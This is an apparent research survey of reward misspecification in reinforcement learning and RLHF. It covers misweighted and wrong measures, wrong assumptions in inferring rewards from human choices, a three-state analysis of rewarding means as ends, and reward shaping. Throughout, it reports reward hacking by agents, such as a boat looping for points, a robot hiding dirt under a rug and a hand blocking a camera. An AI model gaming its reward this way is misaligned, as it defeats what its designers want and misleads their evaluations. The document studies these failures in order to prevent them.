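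The distinction is still useful because real designers have short lists of measurements, and adjusting the weights can correct a badly balanced reward but cannot restore a concern missing from the list. Liu and colleagues train an agent to do well under the worst reward that remains sufficiently correlated with the proxy. In one version of the method, the candidate rewards are different weightings of the measurements already in the proxy. That version lost some of its advantage when the researchers evaluated it with measurements that appeared only in the true reward. A more general version, which does not assume a fixed list, was hardly affected.

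Designers can best use these types as prompts for checking a reward. Fixing wrong weights means changing the trade-off between things the designer already measures. Fixing a wrong measure requires new data, and fixing a scope error requires collecting the same kind of data in more places or over a longer period, which may be expensive.

### Paying for a means

A reward for keeping the queen in chess can be classified in three ways under this scheme. It is misweighting if keeping the queen is treated as a desideratum whose true weight is zero. It is an ontological error if the designer measures success by the pieces on the board instead of the result. If the designer scores only the first ten moves and takes the queen's survival as a good sign, it looks like an error of scope, because the measurement stops before the game is decided.

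The traffic example raises the same issue. People mostly want to go fast to arrive sooner, so a proxy that replaces commute time with speed replaces an end with a means. This is conflation only in a loose sense, because strict conflation mixes the true reward with the value function. It can still be harmful, since stopping the car on the ramp raises the speed of traffic but makes the journey longer.

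Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an example in which a proxy rewards both a real means to the goal and a false one. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells, and the true reward counts the pieces of dirt it drops in a bin. The proxy counts the cells that a sensor does not read as dirty. Picking up dirt raises the proxy and is a necessary step towards disposal. Covering dirt with a rug raises the proxy just as much but does not help dispose of the dirt. An agent trained on the proxy covered two pieces and put none in the bin.

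Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning to its training. The new agent stopped using the rug. It picked up three pieces and delivered two, so one piece earned proxy reward without reaching the bin. Pan and colleagues would presumably call the whole proxy ontological, because the sensor reading replaces disposal. But that label leaves out a difference that matters for repairing the reward. Rewarding a pickup does no harm as long as delivery follows, whereas covering dirt is never part of cleaning.

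Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) lists the three types of misspecification among the conditions under which AI systems come to pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. An agent might seek resources even under a perfect reward function, because they help it achieve whatever it is rewarded for. A reward function that directly rewards acquiring resources is itself faulty, whether or not the agent would have sought them anyway.

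### The same difference from different causes

The labels describe how a proxy differs from the true reward, but not why. A city might reward speed because speed sensors are cheap, because its engineers believe that faster traffic always means shorter commutes, or because a reward model learned from people's choices to favour speed. The remedy depends on the reason, as it does with the bonus for keeping the queen.

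The type of an error also doesn't determine how it affects training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by their effect on training, and one of the harmful kinds still gives the best answer the highest proxy reward. Suppose a model's answers currently earn a proxy reward of 0.4 on average, a bad answer earns 0.6 and the best answer earns 0.9. Training can drift towards the bad answer because it scores above average, and can stall there for a long time, even though maximising the proxy would eventually lead to the best answer. Any of the three types of error could produce these rewards.

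Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair proxies without identifying the type of misspecification. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction for each transition from one state to the next, which is possible for any error. They train a policy on the current proxy and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. They then learn a correction from these preferences, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy rewarded too highly, and repeat the process. In tests on traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, two rounds of correction outperformed every alternative method except in traffic, where one alternative did equally well.

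They also believe that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up over time, as when an agent in a racing game circles through the same checkpoints forever. Others arise because people fail to predict which actions will earn the most. Either mistaken belief about consequences could lead to a bad proxy, whether a wrong weight or a wrong measure.

Repairing a reward from preferences requires a further assumption about how preferences relate to rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories instead of short segments to reduce the damage if that assumption is wrong. In their main experiments, a simulated judge generated the preferences using the assumed formula, so the assumption was correct by construction.

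## Wrong assumptions about human feedback

Any method that learns a reward from people has to assume a formula for how their wants determine their choices, although real people do not follow one. The method then observes what people do and looks for the wants that best explain it under that formula. If the formula is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even when the feedback is honest and the calculation is correct. Several researchers have therefore classified errors in learned rewards by the assumption that caused them.

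The feedback may be a choice between two stretches of behaviour, as in RLHF, or a demonstration, in which a person performs the task. Inferring a reward from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

### Options the person never had

A person's choice is evidence of her tastes only when compared with the options she turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person chose from. For example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

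The choice formula from RLHF shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the robot starts undecided about whether the flashy packet is worth 3 more to her than the dull one or 3 less. Under the formula, the probability of her purchase is about 95% if the flashy packet is worth 3 more and about 5% if it is worth 3 less, so the robot becomes 95% confident that it is worth 3 more. If the robot had known that she saw only one packet, it would have considered her purchase equally likely in both cases and stayed undecided.

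Freedman and colleagues classify a robot's errors about a person's options by how the assumed options compare with the real ones, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined. They leave out cases where the person does something outside the robot's assumed options, because the robot can then detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour. For the rest, they simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, with 24 trials per class. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earns than one given the person's real options. Negative regret means the false assumption helped.

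| Class | Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best one? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the false assumption often made no difference. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases of high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. In one illustration, the person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and wrongly assumes that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava. Her choice therefore looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

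A1 and A2 are provably neutral, but only when averaged together. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. If a designer consistently overlooks people's options, the errors all go in one direction and do not cancel out.

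Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot err towards assuming the person had more options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. If the person had the best option, assuming extra ones does little harm, since she would have rejected them anyway. But this advice has limits, since the robot's mistake in the peanut example was to assume too many options.

### Biased people treated as rational

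Even a learner with the right set of options may have a wrong model of how people choose among them. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational), meaning they make mistakes but choose better actions more often. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested what happens when the mistakes are systematic. It simulated people who were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, weighed losses more heavily than gains or cared too little about the future. Simulation made it possible to compare each inferred reward with the true one, which nobody knows for a real person.

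One simulated person walks across a small grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. She plans only a few steps ahead, so she heads for the nearby reward at the bottom without considering the one at the top. A noisily rational person would take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality therefore infers that she values the bottom reward almost as much as the top one, or more, although her route is no evidence of how she would compare them.

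Chan and colleagues found that such inferences could be worse than making none. In one set of tests, the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. A learner that ignores the evidence gives the true reward a 1 in 64 probability, but one that misreads it can become confident in a wrong candidate and give the true reward a much lower probability.

When the learner knew the bias, however, biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. Their behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the reward.

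The learner often did better with an inexact model of the bias than by assuming noisy rationality. This was true when the model specified the type of bias but not its strength, and when it treated one form of short-sightedness as another, such as a fixed planning horizon as steep discounting of later rewards. These results are encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not have identified.

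It is hard to learn both a person's reward and her bias from the same behaviour, because different combinations of the two can explain it. Someone who always buys the flashy packet may love it, or she may hate it and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring simple explanations does not rule out ones like the second.

### Ambiguity and false assumptions

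Even with a correct model of behaviour, a learner may be unable to settle on one reward, a problem called ambiguity. Alice may choose vegetables because she likes them or because she cares about her health, and a million similar choices would fit both explanations. The peanut purchase was different because the robot's assumption made the evidence clearly favour one wrong answer.

More data of the same kind resolves neither ambiguity nor a false assumption. A new kind of observation, such as how Alice responds when offered an equally healthy ice cream, can reduce ambiguity, and until then a careful learner can treat both explanations as possible. If the learner's assumption is false, extra evidence can make the learner more confident in its error.

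In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse both problems for a learner with unlimited data. They examine three standard models of behaviour, in which people always act optimally, are noisily rational, or maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. If either of the last two models is correct, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Optimal behaviour usually does not determine the ranking of inferior policies.

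These guarantees hold only in the environment where the learner observed the person. Suppose she walks on a slippery grid, where each step she attempts is equally likely to go straight ahead, veer diagonally left or veer diagonally right. One reward function gives 3 for a step straight to the right. Another gives −3 for that step and 3 for each rightward diagonal. Both give the opposite rewards for the matching steps to the left, and 0 for straight steps up or down. On this grid, each attempted step has the same average reward under both functions (1 for trying to go right), so no behaviour can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

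When the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong, the consequences depend on what the learner needs to know. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The noisily rational model still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, the only error this model tolerates is a wrong temperature, the parameter for how consistently people choose the better action. Doubling a person's consistency has the same effect on their behaviour as doubling all their rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

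A slight error in the discount rate, the factor γ that shrinks later rewards, may not be as harmless. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so designers are bound to get the rate somewhat wrong.

A small error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can lead to an error of any size in the inferred reward. Suppose a person can go from start to finish directly or stop at a midpoint on the way. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, add 90 to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. If γ is 0.9, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the altered function fits equally well. This is potential-based shaping, which is harmless at the discount factor it was designed for. But if the person's real discount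 factor is 0.91, the altered function makes the detour worse by 1, and changes a hundred times as large would make it worse by 100. A learner that assumes 0.9 cannot exclude these functions, however large the changes are.

Skalse and Abate prove that all three standard models have this weakness in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This is a worst-case result, however, and it depends on large rewards that nearly cancel out. If the designer knew that every step was worth between −1 and 1, the amount subtracted in the example could be at most 2, and the detour would be misjudged by at most 0.02. Restricting the candidate rewards this way might avoid the problem, but the designer has to be sure that the true reward is still among them.

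A wrong discount rate also does less damage if the developer only wants to reproduce the person's behaviour. Suppose she is noisily rational and the developer uses the learned reward in the same environment with the same wrong rate. The best policy is then still correct, because it takes the actions she took most often. Errors appear when someone corrects the rate, changes the environment or treats the reward as a description of what she wants.

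### Where RLHF goes wrong

RLHF avoids some of these difficulties. When people compare two chatbot answers, the learner knows which options they had. But RLHF still needs assumptions about how people judge the answers, and it can fail in other ways. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort RLHF's problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separate problems that better practice could solve from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF, though they call this distinction soft.

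People can give poor feedback because they cannot see what matters. Researchers once trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using judgements from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it.

The form of the feedback can also leave out information, such as how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one type of answer is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. People who compare them case by case will prefer the first type 60% of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average. If a reward model is trained on these choices without the details that distinguish the cases, it will favour the first type.

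In reward modelling, Casper and colleagues distinguish a misspecified problem from poor generalisation. The problem is misspecified when no reward model of the assumed kind could represent what people want. For example, developers usually fit one reward function to many people's choices and treat their disagreements as noise. In several large projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. If a minority consistently wants something different, the single function favours the majority, even when the individual choices are accurate.

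A reward model can generalise poorly even when the assumptions and the feedback are both correct. If correct answers in the training data also tend to sound confident, the model may learn to score confidence. It will then predict people's choices well until it is given an answer that is confident and wrong. Examples that separate confidence from correctness would help with this, but they would not make one reward function fit people who want different things. Casper and colleagues also count some ambiguity as poor generalisation, since different reward models can fit even unlimited feedback equally well.

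Other problems arise when developers train the policy. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers and so tends to reduce variety. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after RLHF. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

A more recent repair method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues helps with poor generalisation, but not with a false assumption about how people choose.

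Two papers from 2026 add to the case against a single score. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks whether developers should build preferences into training or train a model to estimate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. If a hospital considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should treat anyone whose probability of illness is at least 10%. A hospital that weighs these errors differently can use the same estimates with another threshold. But if training with the first hospital's weighting leads a model to give patients at 5% and 20% nearly the same score, no later threshold can separate them.

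Gans extends this argument to RLHF and concludes that training a language model towards one fixed set of priorities makes it less adaptable and can amplify errors in the reward. The argument is theoretical, and Gans accepts that building in preferences can be better when users struggle to apply them to probabilities.

Parris (2026) suggests in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* that a single score also combines people's different reasons for disliking an answer. One person may mark an answer down because it is false and another because it admits uncertainty, and training on the combined score might discourage models from expressing honest doubt. Parris proposes scoring these reasons separately but reports no experiments, so this remains a hypothesis.

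### People who look ahead

One of the misspecified assumptions that Casper and colleagues list concerns regret, which W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied in 2022. The usual RLHF formula scores a stretch of behaviour only by its partial return, which assumes that people judge what they see and ignore what they expect to follow.

Suppose people compare two sequences of ten chess moves, neither of which finishes the game. The true reward is 0 in every position, so the formula predicts that they will choose each sequence half the time. But most players would prefer the sequence in which their side keeps its queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. The fitting procedure can fit this preference only by assigning reward to positions with the queen.

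The chess players think about the end of the game, but the formula stops at the tenth move, so the fitting procedure treats their beliefs about the rest of the game as a liking for the queen. The robot in the peanut example made the same kind of error when it treated the shopper's failure to notice a packet as a matter of taste. The short-sighted walker presented the opposite problem, since she planned only a few steps ahead while the learner assumed she had considered the whole grid.

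Collecting more comparisons of unfinished games would only strengthen the evidence for rewarding the queen. To correct the error, designers would have to show people finished games or use a formula that accounts for what those people expect to happen next.

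## Treating means as ends: a definition and an example

In chess, keeping the queen is valuable because it helps a player win. A reward model that learns to reward positions in which the player still has her queen treats part of their value as reward. Programmers do the same deliberately when they add a bonus for progress. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues define this error, call it conflation, and use an environment with only three states to show how much damage a small amount of it can do.

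### The degree of conflation

A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c, k and β, with c above 0 and β above 0 but no greater than 1, such that in every state s

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

As before, r is the true reward and V is the value function. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on value, β, is the degree of conflation. It ranges from 0, where the reward function is correct, to 1, where the agent receives the whole value of a state as a reward for being there.

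The numbers c and k allow for differences of scale and shift, which don't affect the ranking of policies and so shouldn't affect β either. The definition also requires r and V to differ by more than scale and shift, because otherwise mixing them would have no effect. Each proxy then has at most one β.

The two chess positions with ten moves left both have a reward of 0, but the one with the queen has a value 1.6 higher. If β is 0.1 and there is no rescaling, the proxy gives 0.16 more for the better position, and the agent receives this extra reward on every move that it keeps such a position. After seven moves, the extra reward adds up to more than the 1 that the true reward function gives for winning. Even a low degree of conflation can therefore produce a large reward for the means.

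### Three states

The example has a common state, an instrumental state and a terminal state. In each one the agent chooses between "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

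For example, a salesperson might wait for customers, spend an unpaid day on a proposal when a customer appears, and earn a large commission the next day. Choosing "stay" in the instrumental state would mean polishing the same proposal forever.

If M is large, the best policy is always to move. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the values in Marklund and colleagues' example. The agent then spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, followed by one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 19 every 17 steps, so its average reward ρ is 19/17, or about 1.12. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns an average of −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call a policy with this average severely misaligned, because no policy can do worse.

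The values follow from the equation V(s) = r(s) − ρ + E[V(next state)]. Only differences between values matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The terminal state leads back to the common state and has a value of 20 − 1.12, or about 18.9. The instrumental state leads to the terminal state and has a value of −1 − 1.12 + 18.9, or about 16.8. The instrumental state therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but almost the highest value.

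### How much conflation it takes

Mixing these rewards and values gives the proxy. With no rescaling, its rewards are

- common state: 0
- instrumental state: −(1 − β) + 16.8β = 17.8β − 1
- terminal state: 20(1 − β) + 18.9β = 20 − 1.1β

An agent that stays in the instrumental state receives 17.8β − 1 on every step. An agent that always moves receives the instrumental and terminal rewards once every 17 steps. Staying is better under the proxy when

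17.8β − 1 > [(17.8β − 1) + (20 − 1.1β)] / 17

which is true once β exceeds about 0.126. Just below that point the best policy under the proxy is still the best policy under the true reward, with an average of 1.12. Just above it, the average true reward drops to −1, with nothing in between.

Marklund and colleagues don't calculate this threshold, but it follows from applying their definition to their example. It is low because the agent can seldom reach the terminal state. The reward of 20 for reaching it, spread over 17 steps, comes to little more than 1 per step. At the threshold, the instrumental state yields a proxy reward of only 1.24, which matches the whole cycle because the agent can collect it on every step.

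In a more extreme version, M is 200 and ε is 1/150. The best average reward is 199/152, or about 1.31, but the threshold falls to about 0.012. The same calculation gives thresholds for the versions Marklund and colleagues draw with smaller values of M and larger values of ε.

| ε | M | Best average true reward | β above which staying is better under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
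| 1/15 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 1/5 | 20 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 1/15 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 1/150 | 200 | 1.31 | 0.012 |

When ε is small and M is large, the threshold is close to ε + 1/M, so changing only one of them has a limited effect. The threshold never falls below about 0.07 if ε stays at 1/15, however large M becomes, or below 0.05 if M stays at 20, however small ε becomes.

Marklund and colleagues introduce their result with a simpler proxy, which equals the true reward everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20. They say the agent will remain there for small ε and large M, but the size of M makes no difference, because every proxy reward is proportional to it. Staying earns M/20 per step, while always moving earns M/20 + M once every 1/ε + 2 steps, so staying is better only if ε is below 1/19. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the agent would earn 1 per step by staying and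 21/17, or about 1.24, by moving on, so this proxy does no harm. With ε at 1/20, moving on would earn about 0.95, so the agent would stay.

### The theorem and its geometry

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the calculation. It assumes that the degree to which the proxy conflates reward and value never falls below some fixed positive minimum, however small, as M and ε vary. Then, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. For a minimum of 0.01, for example, M = 300 and ε = 1/300 are sufficient.

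By the theorem, every degree of conflation is unsafe in some version of the example, but not necessarily in all of them. When M is 20 and ε is 1/15, for instance, a proxy with a β of 0.1 leaves the best policy unchanged. This proxy is still hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because it wrongly ranks staying in the instrumental state above staying in the common state. But an agent that fully optimises the proxy will not stay in either state.

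An equilateral triangle helps explain why the result changes so abruptly. Its bottom left corner represents the common state, its bottom right corner the instrumental state and its top corner the terminal state. Each policy is a point whose position shows the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. A policy that keeps the agent always in the instrumental state is at the bottom right corner. No policy is at the top corner, because the agent cannot remain in the terminal state. Under the policy that always moves, the agent spends 1/17 of its time there, so the policy's point is 1/17 of the way up. The points for all possible policies form a very flat triangle along the bottom of the large one, with this policy at its peak.

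A reward function appears on the same diagram as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The best policy is the point of the flat triangle that lies farthest in that direction. The terminal reward is so large that the arrow for the true reward points almost straight up, which makes the peak the best policy. The arrow for V leans far to the right, because the instrumental state has almost as much value as the terminal state. Mixing some of V into the proxy therefore turns the proxy's arrow to the right.

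The best policy, which is the point farthest along the arrow, switches from the peak to the instrumental corner when the arrow crosses the line perpendicular to the edge between them. That edge slopes down only slightly from the peak, so the line is nearly vertical and a small turn is enough to cross it. The turn from the true reward's arrow to the line is about 5.6 degrees when M is 20 and ε is 1/15, and about 0.6 degrees when M is 200 and ε is 1/150.

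Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same geometry applies in larger environments. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent policies by visit counts. The possible counts form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. As the angle between the proxy and the true reward grows, the best policy under the proxy eventually jumps from one corner to another.

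To see how often stronger optimisation backfires, they generated many small random environments and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose at first as they optimised the proxy harder, then fell. The proxies' errors were random, so this figure doesn't show how often conflation does harm. It does suggest that a policy can end up at the wrong corner even when the reward function doesn't confuse means with ends. Conflation is particularly dangerous in the three-state example because the critical angle is tiny and adding value shifts the proxy in exactly the wrong direction.

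Karwowski and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can avoid the fall by stopping optimisation early. In their tests, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The method would be hard to use when an error of a few degrees can change the result, because the designer would have to know the angle very precisely or stop almost at once.

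### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. There must be high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose reward is well below average.

The example requires that the agent can stay in the instrumental state but not in the terminal state. If the agent could stay in the terminal state, that state would have both the highest reward and the highest value, so every mixture of reward and value would rank it first and the agent would remain there. If the agent could not stay in the instrumental state, it could collect the proxy reward for the means only by going on to the end, so a bonus in the instrumental state would make the right policy more attractive.

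The true reward of the instrumental state determines how much harm the error does. If it were 1 instead of −1, the best average would be 21/17, or about 1.24, and an agent stuck in that state would still average 1. Its owner might hardly notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

The bonus for keeping the queen partly fits the conditions. A chess program can win only once per game, but it can keep its queen for many moves without winning. Suppose it normally plays 40 moves a game, wins three games in four and has its queen for three-quarters of its moves. With a bonus of b per move, ordinary play earns an average of 0.0125 + 0.75b per move. If the program could prolong a game forever with its queen on the board, it would earn b per move. It would therefore do better by never finishing a game if b exceeded 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a win. Real chess largely prevents this, because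 players can claim a draw after repeated positions or fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. These rules, which are separate from the reward function, keep the agent from visiting the valuable states as often as it likes.

A designer can use the conditions as a warning even without knowing β. Rewarding the step just before success is risky if that step can go on indefinitely and success ends the activity or leads to a long wait.

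### Exact mixtures and a single example

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions. With three states, an exact mixture is easy to find because, ignoring scale and shift, reward functions differ by only one number. Even the simpler proxy that gives M/20 for the means is a mixture, with a β of about 0.11 when M is 20 and ε is 1/15. With a million states, the same β would have to fit every state. A programmer who adds a bonus for the queen but none for the rooks has rewarded a means without producing an exact mixture.

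Marklund and colleagues expect real proxies to reflect anticipated reward in a less regular way, especially when developers learn them from people's choices, and they leave a looser definition for later work. The example depends little on the exact definition. When M is 20, ε is 1/15 and the proxy gives the common state 0, the agent gets stuck whenever the proxy gives the instrumental state more than a sixteenth of what it gives the terminal state. This is true whether the instrumental state's reward came from a weighted average, a guess or a typing error.

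The definition also covers only means that are actually useful, because V describes where states actually lead under the best policy. If a designer rewards something she wrongly believes to be useful, the proxy contains her beliefs instead of the true values. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) allows for such mistakes by modeling people's choices with a value function that expresses what a person expects and may be inaccurate. A definition of conflation based on such a function would cover more real errors, but the degree of conflation would then depend on whose beliefs the function expressed.

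The more serious limit is that Theorem 1 covers only this one family of three-state environments. The two conditions plausibly explain why the example fails, but nobody has yet proved that they produce the same failure in general. They also don't specify how rare, how valuable and how far below average the states must be, and in the example those quantities determine the outcome. A β of 0.1 is harmless in one version of the example and disastrous in another with the same structure.

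The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy under the proxy, but training may stop before it does. This could help, because an agent that never discovers the advantage of staying in the instrumental state would keep moving on. It could also hurt, because an agent that finds the instrumental state early might settle there even when the proxy's best policy is the right one.

### Discounting and tasks that end

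The results so far depend on judging policies by their average reward over an endless run. Marklund and Van Roy reach this criterion by letting the discount factor γ approach 1, so that a policy with a higher average always ranks higher and temporary gains matter only between policies with equal averages. Many reinforcement learning agents instead use a γ clearly below 1.

In the three-state example, a lower γ makes the agent less prone to the mistake of staying in the instrumental state. The agent can leave and collect the terminal reward on the next step, and a lower γ gives less weight to the long wait that follows. With M at 20, ε at 1/15 and the same proxy as before, staying becomes better once β exceeds about 0.14 for a γ of 0.99, about 0.22 for a γ of 0.9, and about 0.62 for a γ of 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that true reward fell less for short-sighted agents in their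 random environments.

With a γ of 0.9, the discounting that provides this protection also shrinks a reward 50 steps away to about half a percent of its size, so the agent may never work towards a distant goal. This drawback doesn't appear in the example because the goal there is only one step beyond the means.

Ending the task at the terminal state makes the problem worse. Without discounting, the value of a state is the total reward still to come, which is 20 in the terminal state and 19 in both of the others. The proxy gives 19β for each step in the common state, and with no time limit the agent can collect that forever. Any β above 0 leads it to wait there and never finish, for a true reward of 0 instead of 19. Adding a constant to every reward also matters again, as it did for the robot in the maze. Subtracting 19β from each step would remove the reason to wait, so a definition that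 ignores such constants doesn't fit these tasks.

People who train agents by hand produce a similar failure. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people teach a simulated robot to reach a goal on a 30-cell grid by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. When the task ended at the goal, performance was best at low discount factors (γ) and collapsed as γ approached 1. The trainers rewarded more than they punished, and 86.6% of them created what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, loops that the robot could repeat for a net gain. A robot that gave future reward nearly full weight got more by repeating such a loop than by reaching the goal, after which it would receive no more reward.

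When reaching the goal instead sent the robot back to the start and the task continued, performance was generally high at every γ below 1. The task also continues in the three-state example, but the agent there gets stuck because success is followed by an average of 15 steps without reward, whereas the robot could start earning rewards again as soon as it was back at the start. The comparison is loose, because the trainers were judging the robot's actions and their feedback may not have been a mixture of reward and value.

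A fixed number of steps limits the damage if the agent can see how many remain. Suppose M is 20, ε is 1/15 and β is 0.2. The agent then does best under the proxy by waiting in the instrumental state until the end and moving on in time to collect the terminal reward. If it arrives there with ten steps left, its true reward is nine steps at −1 each plus 20, or 11. With 100 steps left it earns −79, while always moving on would have earned about 126. Short episodes can therefore make a badly conflated reward look tolerable, and a developer who then runs the agent for longer may get a much worse result than expected.

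The outcome is different if the proxy rewards good decisions instead of good situations. An action's advantage measures how much worse it is than the best available action in expected future reward, so the best action scores 0 and all others score less. In the three-state example, leaving the instrumental state has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −2.1. An agent rewarded with these numbers would lose about 2.1 on every step it stayed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the set of best policies, whatever the agent's discount factor.

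Advantage also contains information about means, since computing it requires knowing where each action leads. It is safe because an agent cannot build up a positive total by repeating any sequence of actions. An approximation may lose this property. Knox and colleagues found that if the best action in some state scores slightly above or below 0, the effect depends on the loops, or paths that return to the same state. If a loop has a positive total, an agent can keep repeating it forever, even if the error at each step is small.

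## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers often deliberately reward the means to a goal, because a reward that arrives only at the end of a task gives a learner little information. Suppose a robot must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row to open a door, and gets a reward only when the door opens. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and a failure doesn't show which choice was wrong. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a million. A small reward for each correct choice would make the task easy. Researchers call this reward shaping. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits it with successes in games as complex as Dota 2, but also lists cases in which it went wrong.

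### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They succeeded, but along the way they found that an agent rewarded for moving towards the goal could learn to ride in small circles and never arrive. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Forbes and colleagues also mention a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

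In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

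In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the boat as a case of badly designed shaping. The description fits the result, but the OpenAI researchers had not added a bonus to speed up learning. The targets were part of the game's own scoring system, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Most human players want to finish the race anyway, so the points do not distract them from it.

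Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against rewarding subgoals at all. The online notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* give the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and so may pursue captures even when this loses the game. The advice is safe, but it leaves the designer with the original problem of the robot at the door, which gets no reward until it first succeeds.

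### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give feedback on progress without changing which policies are best. The designer attaches a score Φ, called the potential, to every state. In a navigation task, Φ might be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

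γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor. The proof takes only a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

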